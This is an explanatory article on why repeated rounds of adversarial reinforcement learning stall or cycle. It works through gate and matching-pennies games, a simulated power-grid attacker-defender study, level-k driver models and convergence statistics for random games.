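# Convergence and stalled learning in repeated rounds of adversarial reinforcement learning

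## Two learners trained against each other in rounds

Adversarial reinforcement learning trains two programs with opposed goals against each other. For example, one program may try to break into a computer network while the other tries to keep it out. Engineers often train them in rounds, holding one side fixed while they train the other to beat it, then switching sides. They hope each round will produce a stronger attacker and a stronger defender. After some rounds, though, the scores often stop moving, and it is not obvious what that means.

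In reinforcement learning, at each step the learner observes something about its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and it often outputs a probability for each possible action rather than a single action. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

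A recent example comes from quantum cryptography. In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) trained an eavesdropper to decide whether to intercept each quantum bit on a line or let it pass. The eavesdropper earns 1 for a correct reading, loses 1 for a wrong one, gains 2 for every checkpoint it survives, and loses 50 when the detector catches it. Its policy is a table with 3,360 rows, one for each combination of the last announced error rate, the number of interceptions so far in the current block of 100 bits, and the position of that block in the session. The detector also learns, adapting the threshold at which it raises the alarm.

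### A small game, and what freezing one side does to it

A two-player game is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss, so a single number describes each outcome. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a zero-sum game with two actions per side. To illustrate its payoffs, suppose an attacker strikes either the north or the south gate of a compound, and a defender can guard only one. The attacker gains 2 by striking the north gate unguarded, gains 1 by striking the south gate unguarded, and loses 1 by striking a guarded gate.

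| Attacker's score | Defender guards south | Defender guards north |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes north | 2 | −1 |
| Attacker strikes south | −1 | 1 |

If the defender is frozen at a policy of choosing a gate by a fair coin toss, striking north earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and striking south earns 0. Because the defender no longer adapts, the attacker only has to learn which gate has the higher average reward, as if it were choosing between two slot machines.

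This carries over to games that unfold over many steps. Write T(s′ | s, a, d) for the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the attacker does a and the defender does d, and D(d | s) for the probability that the frozen defender does d in state s. From the attacker's side, the game moves with probability

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_d D(d | s) · T(s′ | s, a, d),

and the rewards average out in the same way. The defender has disappeared into the averages. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the learner's own action. Any ordinary algorithm applies to it. Garrido-Merchán states this as an exact result, on the condition that the frozen policy really stays the same. A defender with a memory still fits, but its memory then counts as part of the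 state, and if the attacker cannot see that memory, the attacker has a problem with hidden information. A defender that is itself learning does not fit, because the probabilities P then drift while the attacker trains.

### Best response, equilibrium and game value

The policy that solves the single-agent problem is a best response, meaning that no other policy scores higher against that fixed opponent. Against the coin-tossing defender, simple arithmetic shows that the best response is to strike north every time. In a large game, reinforcement learning has to search for a best response with a finite amount of play, so it finds an approximate one, which may score lower than a true one. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as an ε-best response when no other policy scores more than ε higher against the same opponent. Outside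 small games, ε is usually unknown.

A best response to one opponent can do terribly against another. For example, an attacker that always strikes north loses 1 every time to a defender that always guards north. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. No pair of fixed choices in the gate game is a Nash equilibrium, because in each of the four pairs one side would do better by switching.

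At equilibrium, both sides choose between the gates at random. If the defender guards south with probability q, the attacker earns an average of 3q − 1 by striking north and 1 − 2q by striking south. These are equal at q = 0.4, so the attacker then has no reason to prefer either gate. The same calculation for the defender shows that the attacker strikes north with probability 0.4. With these probabilities the attacker averages 0.2, which is the game value. The attacker's strategy secures this average whatever the defender does, and the defender's strategy prevents the attacker from averaging more. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value.

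The guarantee makes scores hard to interpret. Against the equilibrium defender, every attacker averages 0.2, including the one that always strikes north and would lose to any defender that adjusted to it. A score describes a pair of policies, not either policy alone. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with a longer game whose value is 4.737, in which one pair of policies earns the first player 6.711 because the second player isn't playing a best response. Researchers therefore also measure exploitability, the average amount the two sides could gain by switching to best responses, which is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

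Many attack-and-defence problems are only roughly zero-sum. In the power-grid study of Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012), *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker earns a point for each moment the voltage is out of bounds, while the defender is penalised by the square of every deviation, so their goals conflict but their rewards do not sum to zero. Best responses and Nash equilibria are still defined in such games, but there is generally no single game value.

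### The level recursion

Training in rounds chains these single-agent problems together. Start from a hand-written or untrained policy for each side, A_0 for the attacker and D_0 for the defender. Then, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- A_k = approximate best response to D_(k−1)
- D_k = approximate best response to A_(k−1)

The number k is the policy's level. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019) describes the procedure as a loop that loads the current level's policy, gives it to every player except the learner, trains the learner, and saves the result as the next level. Only one policy trains at a time, which keeps the computation manageable even in a simulated airspace with 180 pilots. Albaba and Yildiz also point out that the behaviour at every level depends on the choice of level 0.

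In the gate game, with exact best responses and a coin toss for both sides at level 0, the recursion runs as follows.

| Level | Attacker strikes | Defender guards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | either gate, by coin toss | either gate, by coin toss |
| 1 | north | north |
| 2 | south | north |
| 3 | south | south |
| 4 | north | south |
| 5 | north | north |

Level 5 repeats level 1, and the sequence starts over. Every attacker from level 1 on scores at least 0.5 against the frozen defender it trained against, above the game value of 0.2, but the equilibrium mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 never appears.

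The recursion consists of two separate sequences. D_0 leads to A_1, then D_2, then A_3, while A_0 leads to D_1, then A_2, then D_3. An engineer who trains one side to completion, freezes it, trains the other and swaps again follows only one of these sequences. Bagunu's eavesdropper and detector alternated in this way for twenty rounds without settling.

The word "level" comes from research on people. The economist Rosemarie Nagel proposed in 1995 that a level-1 player believes everyone else plays without strategy and responds accordingly, a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1, and so on (Gill and Rosokha, 2026, *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*). The usual illustration is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random picks average 50, so a level-1 player chooses 33.3, a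 level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. Everyone chooses 0 at the Nash equilibrium, but a player who climbs one level at a time gets closer to 0 without reaching it.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys experiments on how people respond to unfamiliar games and finds that they mostly reason one to three steps. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) fits data from many games with an average of 1.5 steps. According to *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016), that average implies that 81% of players take at most two steps.

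People reason at a slightly higher level as they gain experience. Gill and Rosokha asked 394 students to choose strategies for 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and to state what they expected others to choose. The share who fitted level 2 but not level 1 rose from 20.1% in the first game to 32.7% in the last. Many students fitted both levels or neither, and the classification did not include levels above 2.

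Lee and colleagues extended the idea from single choices to whole policies. They wanted to predict how human operators and intruders would behave, so only the low levels mattered, and they explicitly presented the result as a non-equilibrium model. Someone who wants a strong policy rather than a lifelike one has no such reason to stop at level 2, so how the sequence behaves at higher levels matters a great deal.

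### Training against a pool, and training both sides at once

Training against only the latest opponent has a well-known weakness, which *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past versions. A common remedy is to keep a pool of all earlier opponents. In the version called fictitious self-play, A_k trains against D_0 through D_(k−1) and meets each equally often. These opponents are all frozen, so the task is still a single-agent one, but with hidden information, because the learner does not know which opponent it has drawn. By round 20 the newest defender appears in only one game in twenty, so the mix of opponents the attacker faces changes little from one round to the next.

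The pool slows training, since many of the old opponents are too weak for the learner to learn from. Prioritised versions therefore draw the harder ones more often. Another family of methods, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats the choice among saved policies as a separate game and solves it to set the sampling probabilities, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. A pool resembles a cognitive hierarchy in human reasoning, the variant of level-k reasoning in which a player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels.

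*PoolFlip* (2025) provides some evidence that the pool makes training steadier. In a cyber-defence game, a defender that responded to five opponents one after another changed its policy in large jumps and learned less stably than one trained with PSRO against a population. The five opponents were scripted, however, so the comparison is more about the order of training than about a contest in which both sides learn.

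In the other common schedule, neither policy is frozen, and both update after every batch of games, each against the other's current version. When a single network plays both sides, *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) calls this naive self-play, the oldest and simplest form of the method. It takes less computation because neither side has to finish a best response before the other continues. But each learner's problem changes during training, so the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer apply. There are also no separate levels, so the engineer has no A_3 to match against D_2 without saved snapshots.

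### When the scores stop changing

A plateau is a stretch of rounds in which a measured score does not change, whatever the reason. The two policies may have reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can improve against the other. They may also be in a cycle. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same face and the other wins 1 if they differ, so each newly trained policy can beat its frozen opponent by exactly 1 every round while the policies repeat the same sequence. Or a learner may have stalled, for instance at a local equilibrium, where no small change to either policy helps and training never reaches a better policy that exists further away.

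## A power-grid experiment in which the second-level attacker was no better than the first

In their power-grid study, Lee and colleagues found that the attacker trained at level 2 scored no higher than the one from level 1. They suggested that it "may be approaching a fixed point in performance", meaning that further rounds would not change its score. Part of this suggestion can be tested with arithmetic because the simulated grid is simple.

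### The circuit and its two controls

The circuit is a single power line with a substation transformer feeding one end, small consumers drawing power in the middle, and a generator at the other end. Voltages are expressed as multiples of the nominal voltage, so 1.0 is ideal. The attacker has broken into the control system and taken over the generator's reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no useful work but shifts the voltage along the line. The defender, who represents a human grid operator, still controls the voltage at the substation.

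Write p for the consumers' demand and q for the attacker's reactive-power setting. With the line properties that Lee and colleagues chose, their equations reduce to

V_consumer = V_substation + 0.03 − 0.045p + 0.03q

V_generator = V_consumer + 0.03 + 0.03q

Demand varies at random between 1.35 and 1.5. A game lasts 100 steps. At each step the defender can raise or lower the substation voltage by 0.02, or leave it alone, within the range 0.90 to 1.10. The attacker picks q from eleven evenly spaced settings between a negative and a positive limit of the same size. That limit is the attacker's strength, and the experiment covers strengths from 0.2 to 1.8. Unlike the defender, the attacker can move from one end of its range to the other in a single step.

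The attacker earns 1 for every step on which the consumer voltage is below 0.95 or above 1.05. The defender's penalty is

((V_consumer − 1)/0.05)² + ((V_generator − 1)/0.05)²,

so the defender also loses points when the generator voltage strays, which is worth nothing to the attacker.

Each side observes only part of the grid. The defender observes all three voltages and the power leaving the substation. The attacker observes the consumer and generator voltages and the generator's output, but not the substation voltage. Each side also receives its own last move and a number that summarises recent events. The attacker's number is an estimate of how the substation voltage has moved, based on comparing each change at the generator with the change the attacker's move should have caused. The defender's number measures how often the substation and generator voltages have recently moved in the same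 direction, since a strong attacker can make them move in opposite directions.

### The hand-written policies and the learner

The level-0 defender, D_0, makes whichever move immediately brings the average of the consumer and generator voltages closest to 1, without considering what may happen next.

The level-0 attacker, A_0, follows what Lee and colleagues call a drift-and-strike policy. It raises q by one setting per step while the consumer voltage is below 1, and lowers it otherwise. D_0 compensates by moving the substation voltage the other way, which brings the line closer to a limit. A_0 strikes once it calculates that a jump in q would push the consumer voltage more than 0.07 away from 1. The defender then needs several steps to recover, and the attacker scores on each of them. At strengths below 0.8, no jump is large enough, and the game settles into a near-standstill. Between 0.8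 and 1.4, A_0 can break only the lower limit. From 1.6 it can break both, and the voltage swings back and forth almost regularly.

The researchers trained the higher levels with SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. SARSA estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the following move. A neural network stores the estimates because the voltages are continuous and would not fit in a table. The policy usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, but random moves become rarer as training goes on.

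When some information is hidden, Lee and colleagues expect SARSA to converge only to a "reasonable policy", and only if the observations contain most of what matters for the next step. The policies trained at each level are therefore approximate best responses.

### What the level-1 policies learned

D_1 trained against A_0 and learned to stop chasing the voltage. At medium strengths, it holds the substation at 1.02. It incurs a small penalty on every step because the average of the other two voltages then sits well above 1, but the consumer voltage stays near 1 and A_0 cannot settle on a direction to drift. At strengths of 1.6 and above, D_1's behavior is more complicated and includes moves that increase its immediate penalty but seem to turn A_0 back mid-drift.

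A_1 trained against D_0 and learned to exploit the chasing by swinging q from one extreme to the other. When the generator pushes the voltages up, D_0 responds by lowering the substation voltage, but A_1 reverses at the same moment, so both changes push the consumer voltage down. When the two fall out of step, A_1 delays its next swing until they are back in step. It also sometimes waits for D_0 to make two downward moves in a row, which lowers the whole oscillation enough to break the lower limit.

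The circuit equations show how much this timing matters. The table gives the swing in consumer voltage when the attacker jumps between extremes while demand stays constant and the substation moves by at most one notch. The permitted band is 0.10 wide, from 0.95 to 1.05.

| Attacker's strength | Substation holds still | Substation moves with the attack | Substation moves against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
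| 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| 1.2 | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.052 |
| 1.6 | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.076 |

At strength 1.6, the swing exceeds the band's width only if the defender's moves add to it. This fits the simulations, in which A_1 broke both limits against D_0 at that strength.

Lee and colleagues also played D_1 against A_1, though the two had not trained together. D_1 mostly kept the consumer voltage within bounds and, at medium strengths, held A_1 to a lower score than D_0 had. But its own penalty was hardly smaller than D_0's, because it let the generator voltage stray.

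### What changed at level 2

D_2 trained against A_1 and had a smaller penalty against it than D_1 did across the range of strengths, and A_1's score fell considerably. At strength 0.7, D_2 rarely moves the substation voltage, which leaves A_1 with nothing to amplify. At higher strengths, D_2 learned the rhythm of A_1's swings and moves against them, as the last column of the table shows.

A_2 trained against D_1 but showed no perceptible gain over A_1. Lee and colleagues tested both attackers against D_0, D_1 and D_2, and the two scored about the same each time. The defenders' scores also barely changed between the two attackers. The remark about a fixed point is based on this result.

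### Why the attacker's score may have stopped rising

A_1 may already have been a best response to D_1, even though it had trained against D_0. This is plausible for weak attackers. Suppose D_1 always keeps the substation at 1.02. Even at peak demand, the consumer voltage then falls below 0.95 only if q is below about −1.08, and no attacker in the experiment is strong enough to push it above 1.05. With a strength of 1, A_1 and A_2 would therefore both score zero, however long they trained. The real D_1 might still change the substation voltage in some situations, and a clever attacker might provoke it to do so.

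For stronger attackers, the same assumption, that D_1 stayed at 1.02, leads to the opposite conclusion. At strength 1.4, an attacker that held q at −1.4 would keep the consumer voltage below 0.95 at every level of demand and score on every step. An attacker that swung between −1.4 and 1.4 would score on only half the steps, since the upward swing takes the voltage to about 1.03, which is within bounds. A_1's swinging would then be far from a best response, and A_2's training would have missed an easy improvement. But D_1 may have raised the substation voltage whenever the consumer voltage stayed low, which would have defeated the constant attack. Playing that attack against D_1 would show whether it works. Lee and colleagues report only games between their level-0, level-1 and level-2 policies.

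The learner may have stalled. D_2's success shows that SARSA could find improvements on this circuit, but the attacker's problem is harder. The attacker has eleven actions to the defender's three, and it cannot see the substation voltage. Its reward is also all or nothing, whereas the defender's penalty changes with every small movement of the voltage. If a new tactic lowers the consumer voltage from 0.98 to 0.951, the attacker has almost succeeded but earns nothing, so the learner gets no signal that the tactic helped.

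It's also possible that A_2 was slightly better, but by too little to detect. Each score is an average over 50 games. If scores typically varied by 0.1 from game to game, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.02, and a real gain of that size could easily go unnoticed. A large hidden improvement is unlikely, because the defenders' penalties, which respond to every deviation at two points on the line, were also nearly the same against both attackers. This suggests that A_1 and A_2 behaved similarly, which would be true whether A_1 was a best response or the learner had stalled.

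### The defender was still improving

Even if A_1 was a best response to D_1, the two policies had not reached an equilibrium, because D_2 was clearly better than D_1 against A_1. At an equilibrium, another round would improve neither side, but this round improved the defender's score while leaving the attacker's unchanged.

One side can easily keep the same policy for a round in a sequence that never settles. In the previous section's gate game, the attacker strikes south at both level 2 and level 3. An engineer who looked only at the attacker would see the same policy twice and might stop. Meanwhile, the defender switches from guarding north to guarding south, and at level 4 the attacker switches too. The same happens in matching pennies.

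The missing test is to train A_3 against D_2, because A_3 would be the first attacker to train against the improved defender. Training a D_3 may add little. If A_2 plays much like A_1, D_3 would face nearly the same opponent as D_2 did and would have little reason to differ from D_2. A_1 and A_2 did equally well against D_2, but neither had trained against it, so that result doesn't show how well A_3 would do.

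If A_3 scored clearly higher against D_2 than A_1 does, the attacker's plateau would have lasted only one round. If no attacker could do better than A_1 against D_2, and D_2 was a true best response to A_1, the two would form a Nash equilibrium. If A_3 did not improve on A_1, that would be weaker evidence than an improvement, because the learner might have stalled again.

A_3 might succeed by pausing for one step. D_2 counters a particular rhythm, so after a pause its moves might add to the attacker's swings again. At strength 1.2, this would increase the swing from 0.052 to 0.092. A_1 already used such delays against D_0. The pause would gain little, however, if D_2 adjusts its timing to what it observes instead of following a fixed rhythm.

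Lee and colleagues had little reason to run this test, since they were modelling people rather than looking for strong policies. They wrote that the model is probably wrong for people who have dealt with each other before, and they expected such people to play somewhere between the level-k predictions and an equilibrium.

### The follow-up on the same circuit

Several of the same researchers studied the circuit again a year later. In *Cyber-Physical Security*, Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013) stopped at a level-1 defender against the level-0 attacker, citing a lack of space and a wish to study the grid's design. The defender could no longer assume that an attacker was present. Each simulated game included one with probability p, and the defender had to perform well either way.

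The study contains evidence that learning can stall on this circuit, though it doesn't test the fixed-point suggestion. The researchers trained seven defenders, each at a different attack probability from 1% to 100%, and tested each at all seven probabilities. Defenders trained with an attacker present in fewer than 10% of games did poorly, while those trained at 20% or more did about equally well. The pattern was much the same at every test probability, so a defender trained at 20% handled rare attacks better than one trained on rare attacks, which had failed to find the better policy. Backhaus and colleagues explain that the learner had encountered too few situations involving an attacker to estimate the value of its actions there. They replaced the learned actions with those of D_0 in situations that came up rarely, but the defenders trained below 10% still did poorly.

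The power-grid experiment used a different algorithm from the 2012 study, one that alternates between estimating the value of each action and shifting the policy towards the better ones. The paper calls the algorithm's stopping point a "fixed point" that indicates a local maximum. Here the term means that a single learner has stopped improving against one frozen opponent, which is a much weaker condition than both policies no longer changing.

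The choice of levels also affects the study's practical conclusion. Assuming that attacks occur 1% of the time, Backhaus and colleagues estimated that each megawatt of generator capacity causes about $108 of damage per hour through poor power quality, compared with $80 for the energy it supplies. That estimate is based on the drift-and-strike attacker, and an attacker trained against the level-1 defender might do more damage.

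### Higher levels in models of drivers

Most later work of this kind models drivers, and it usually stops at level 2 or 3 because people's reasoning usually stops there too. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) trained highway drivers up to level 2 in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, because experiments rarely find people at level 3. Albaba and Yildiz (2020) stopped at level 3 for a similar reason in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*. *Act to Reason* (2021) trains a driver to switch between a fixed set of levels as the traffic changes, instead of adding higher ones.

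A flat reward curve can be misleading even within a single level. Li and colleagues treated training as finished once the average reward changed by less than a set tolerance. In their 2019 review, Albaba and Yildiz plotted the average reward and the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The reward levelled off fairly quickly, but the entropy kept falling slowly because the policy was still changing in situations that seldom came up. The review lists larger cyber-attack scenarios as ongoing work and the stability of level-k reinforcement learning as an open problem.

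The driving studies also show little sign of behaviour moving steadily in one direction as the level rises. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulator in which level-0 drivers are the most cautious, level-1 drivers the most aggressive, and level-2 drivers in between. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019) uses a level-0 driver that treats other cars as stationary obstacles and therefore drives aggressively. The level-1 driver responds cautiously, and the paper omits level 2 because it would behave like level 0 again. These drivers plan ahead with a model of the road instead of learning by trial and error, so a stalled reinforcement learner cannot explain the alternation.

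Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, went further, to level 5. Their odd-numbered levels learn to merge out of a blocked lane, and their even-numbered levels learn to keep to the lane the others want to enter. Each level trains against a random mix of all the lower ones. Levels 1, 3 and 5 merged successfully more than 90% of the time. Level 3 handled higher-level traffic better than level 1 did, but level 5 was hardly better than level 3. The researchers concluded that higher levels might not be needed.

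Stopping there may be sensible for someone who wants a useful merging policy. The result has the same weakness as the power-grid result as evidence of convergence, because it compares only the merging drivers. There was also little room for improvement above 90%, and level 5 started training from level 3's network and met many of the same opponents. Bouton and colleagues note that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

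### Recent work on levels

Cyber-defence research still uses low levels of reasoning. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) assigned the defender to level 1 and a learning attacker to level 0, and did not claim equilibrium play. They compared 80 human defenders with automated ones on a six-node network. Their results show how a score can hide differences between policies. The attacker can compromise at most one node per round, so if all six held equal amounts of data, even the worst defender would protect five sixths of it. All the defenders' averages therefore fell within a narrow band. The ranking of humans and machines also changed during the 40 rounds, which a single average would not show.

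In *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025) built the levels into the learning algorithm. Before each small update, every learner calculates how the others are about to change and revises its own step accordingly. It can repeat this calculation K times. Every revision starts from the same current policy, so a higher K makes the step better informed without adding a round of training. The researchers prove convergence to a local equilibrium under certain conditions, but they tested the method on cooperative tasks, where the learners share a goal.

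## What a fixed point of repeated best responses is, and when there is none

A claim that training in rounds has reached a fixed point may mean that another round would return the same attacker and the same defender. It may mean only that the scores repeat, whether or not the policies do. Or it may mean that neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, as at a Nash equilibrium.

An engineer can check the scores in a training log and check the policies by comparing what they do. It is harder to establish whether either side could gain by changing its policy, because that depends on policies nobody has trained yet. A defender most needs to know this, because at an equilibrium no other attack would do better against the current defence.

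### From unchanged policies to an equilibrium

If the best responses are exact, a pair of policies that repeats is an equilibrium. Suppose round k returns the pair it started from, so that A_k = A_(k−1) = A and D_k = D_(k−1) = D. Then:

- A is a best response to D, because A_k trained against D_(k−1).
- D is a best response to A, because D_k trained against A_(k−1).

An attacker that stays the same for two rounds in a row is enough to show an equilibrium, but one round is not, as the gate game showed. If A_1, A_2 and A_3 are all the same policy A, then D_2 is a best response to A because it trained against A_1, and A is a best response to D_2 because A_3 trained against D_2. A and D_2 therefore form an equilibrium, even if D_1 was different.

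Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so a fixed point may not be an exact Nash equilibrium. A pair of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain more than ε by changing its policy. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Mutual cooperation is an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 2, since either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. Two learners that never discovered defection would still return the same cooperating pair of policies every round.

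The converse can fail even with exact best responses, because several policies may tie for best. In the gate game, every attacker averages 0.2 against the equilibrium defender, so a round that starts at the equilibrium could return an attacker that always strikes north. The next defender would then always guard north, and the sequence would have left the equilibrium.

### Why an equilibrium exists that the levels may never reach

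John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may choose their actions at random. In Garrido-Merchán's summary, the proof uses three properties of the set of best responses to each pair of policies. The set is never empty. It contains every mixture of its members, since if striking north and striking south tie for best, so does any random choice between them. And if a sequence of policy pairs approaches a limit, and their best responses also approach one, the second limit is a best response to the first. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees that some pair of policies belongs to its own set of best responses, and that pair is an equilibrium.

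The proof relies on mixtures, but training against a frozen opponent tends to remove them. A random policy's average score is a weighted average of the scores of its actions, so always playing the best of those actions scores at least as well. The same holds in longer games that reduce to a finite Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. A neural network can easily represent a mixture of 0.4 and 0.6, but training against a frozen opponent does not favor learning one.

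### The cycle in matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads (H) or tails (T), and here the attacker wins when the coins differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose H or T with equal probability, which gives a game value of 0. If both players start at H instead, exact best responses produce the following sequence.

| Level | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's score against the same-level defender | Attacker's score against the defender it trained against |
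|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | H | −1 | none |
| 1 | T | H | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | T | T | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | H | T | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | H | H | −1 | 1 |

At level 1 the attacker switches to T, while the defender keeps H because it matches the level-0 attacker's choice. At level 2 the attacker keeps T because the level-1 defender still shows H, but the defender switches to T to match the level-1 attacker. The attacker switches back to H at level 3 and the defender does so at level 4, which returns both to their starting choices.

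This game has no deterministic fixed point, even though the attacker is the same at levels 1 and 2 while the defender changes, as in the power-grid scores. The earlier argument doesn't apply because the attacker never stays the same for a second round in a row.

The training score stays at 1 throughout, so it doesn't reveal the cycle either. Scores between same-level policies reveal it, but their average over four levels is 0, the game value, even though none of the four pairs is an equilibrium. The attacker also shows heads at half of the levels, which matches its equilibrium probability of 1/2, but only because the game is symmetric. In the gate game, the attacker strikes north at half of the levels in the cycle, while its equilibrium probability of doing so is 0.4.

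*Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) calls such a set of pairs a trap, because a sequence that enters it visits the same pairs forever. When two sides take turns, a trap contains an even number of pairs and at least four, so the trap in matching pennies is the smallest possible. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner which always picks the action with the highest estimated value will cycle in this game whatever its settings.

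### Games in which the levels do settle

One action strictly dominates another if it scores higher whatever the opponent does. Defecting dominates cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore the best response to any opponent, so repeated best responses reach mutual defection after one round from any starting point and stay there.

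Reaching a fixed point can take longer if only one side has a dominated action at first. Suppose the north gate now leads to a treasury, so the attacker gains 4 by striking it if it is unguarded and still gains 2 if it is guarded. The attacker gains 1 by striking the south gate if it is unguarded and loses 2 if it is guarded. Striking north is better whichever gate the defender guards.

| Level | Attacker strikes | Defender guards |
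|---|---|---|
| 0 | either gate, by coin toss | either gate, by coin toss |
| 1 | north | south |
| 2 | north | north |
| 3 | north | north |

The level-1 defender guards south because a coin-tossing attacker then averages 1, compared with 1.5 if the defender guards north. The level-2 defender trained against an attacker that always strikes north, so it guards north, and nothing changes after that.

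The same reasoning applies to any finite game in which repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions leaves one action per side. A strictly dominated action is never a best response, so neither side plays it from level 1 on. Other actions may then become dominated in the smaller game, and neither side plays those from level 2 on. The removals end after finitely many steps, and each side plays its one remaining action at every later level.

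Best responses also settle when both sides want the same thing and take turns. Each change then raises the shared score, as Mimun and colleagues explain, and in a finite game the score cannot rise forever. This argument does not apply when the sides are opposed, because whatever raises the attacker's score lowers the defender's.

Taking turns matters because the level recursion's two separate sequences may settle on different equilibria. This is harmless in a zero-sum game, where any equilibrium attacker and any equilibrium defender together form an equilibrium, but it can do harm in other games. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a couple chooses between opera and football, and both partners earn something if they go to the same event and nothing otherwise. If one starts at the opera and the other at the football, and each then responds to where the other just was, they swap places every round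 and never meet.

### How often best responses settle in random games

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) estimated how common cycles are by filling payoff tables with random numbers and following the best responses. They varied the number of actions and the correlation between the two sides' payoffs, where −1 makes a game zero-sum and 0 leaves the payoffs unrelated. Cycles became more common as games grew larger and more competitive. With 10 actions per side and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games had no cycles. With 30 actions per side and unrelated payoffs, 16% had no cycles, 36% had only cycles, and 48% had both cycles and deterministic equilibria. In those with both, the outcome depended on where play started.

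Cycles also matter for learners that do not jump straight to a best response. Pangallo and colleagues sampled 1,000 games with 20 actions per side and ran six learning rules on them, including a simple form of reinforcement learning, from 100 starting points each. For every rule, the prevalence of cycles accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often learning failed to settle. Learners that failed to settle did not follow the cycles step by step and usually moved chaotically. One rule, fictitious play, settled more often than the cycles predicted because it can reach equilibria that require players to choose actions at random.

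*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact formula for the probability that best responses reach a deterministic equilibrium when two sides with unrelated payoffs take turns. When each side has a large number m of actions, this probability is only about √(π/m), even though about 63% of such games have at least one deterministic equilibrium.

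A rough calculation gives the same result. Suppose the attacker has just responded to some defender. With probability 1/m, the best response to the new attacker is that same defender, and the two form an equilibrium. Otherwise the sequence continues until it returns to an earlier policy, and then it cycles. This takes about √(πm) turns on average, by much the same reasoning as in the birthday problem. Multiplying the number of turns by 1/m gives a probability of about √(π/m) of reaching an equilibrium. A larger game allows more turns before the sequence repeats, but the chance of reaching an equilibrium on each turn falls faster.

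With two players, the order in which they move does not affect this probability, but choosing any improvement instead of the best one does. Heinrich and colleagues cite a result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that players who choose any improvement reach a deterministic equilibrium in almost every large two-player game that has one. An imperfect learner might therefore escape a cycle that would trap a perfect one, though only if the game has a deterministic equilibrium.

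To model partial common interest, Mimun and colleagues gave both players the same payoff in each cell of the table with probability p, and independent payoffs otherwise. For any fixed p above zero, however small, the probability that best responses settle approaches 1 as the game grows. With 100 actions per side, the expected number of deterministic equilibria rises from 1 at p = 0 to about 6 at p = 0.1. When the players' interests are opposed, the number of deterministic equilibria instead tends to zero as the game grows.

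Zero-sum games are the extreme case. A formula that Alan Goldman published in 1957 gives the expected number of deterministic equilibria in a random zero-sum game with n actions per side as

(n!)² / (2n − 1)!

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) use this result in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* and also describe the cycles. A random zero-sum game almost never has more than one deterministic equilibrium, so the formula also gives the probability that one exists. The table compares it with the exact formula of Heinrich and colleagues.

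| Actions per side | Unrelated payoffs: best responses reach a deterministic equilibrium | Zero-sum: a deterministic equilibrium exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 5 | 64% | 4% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 17% | practically never |

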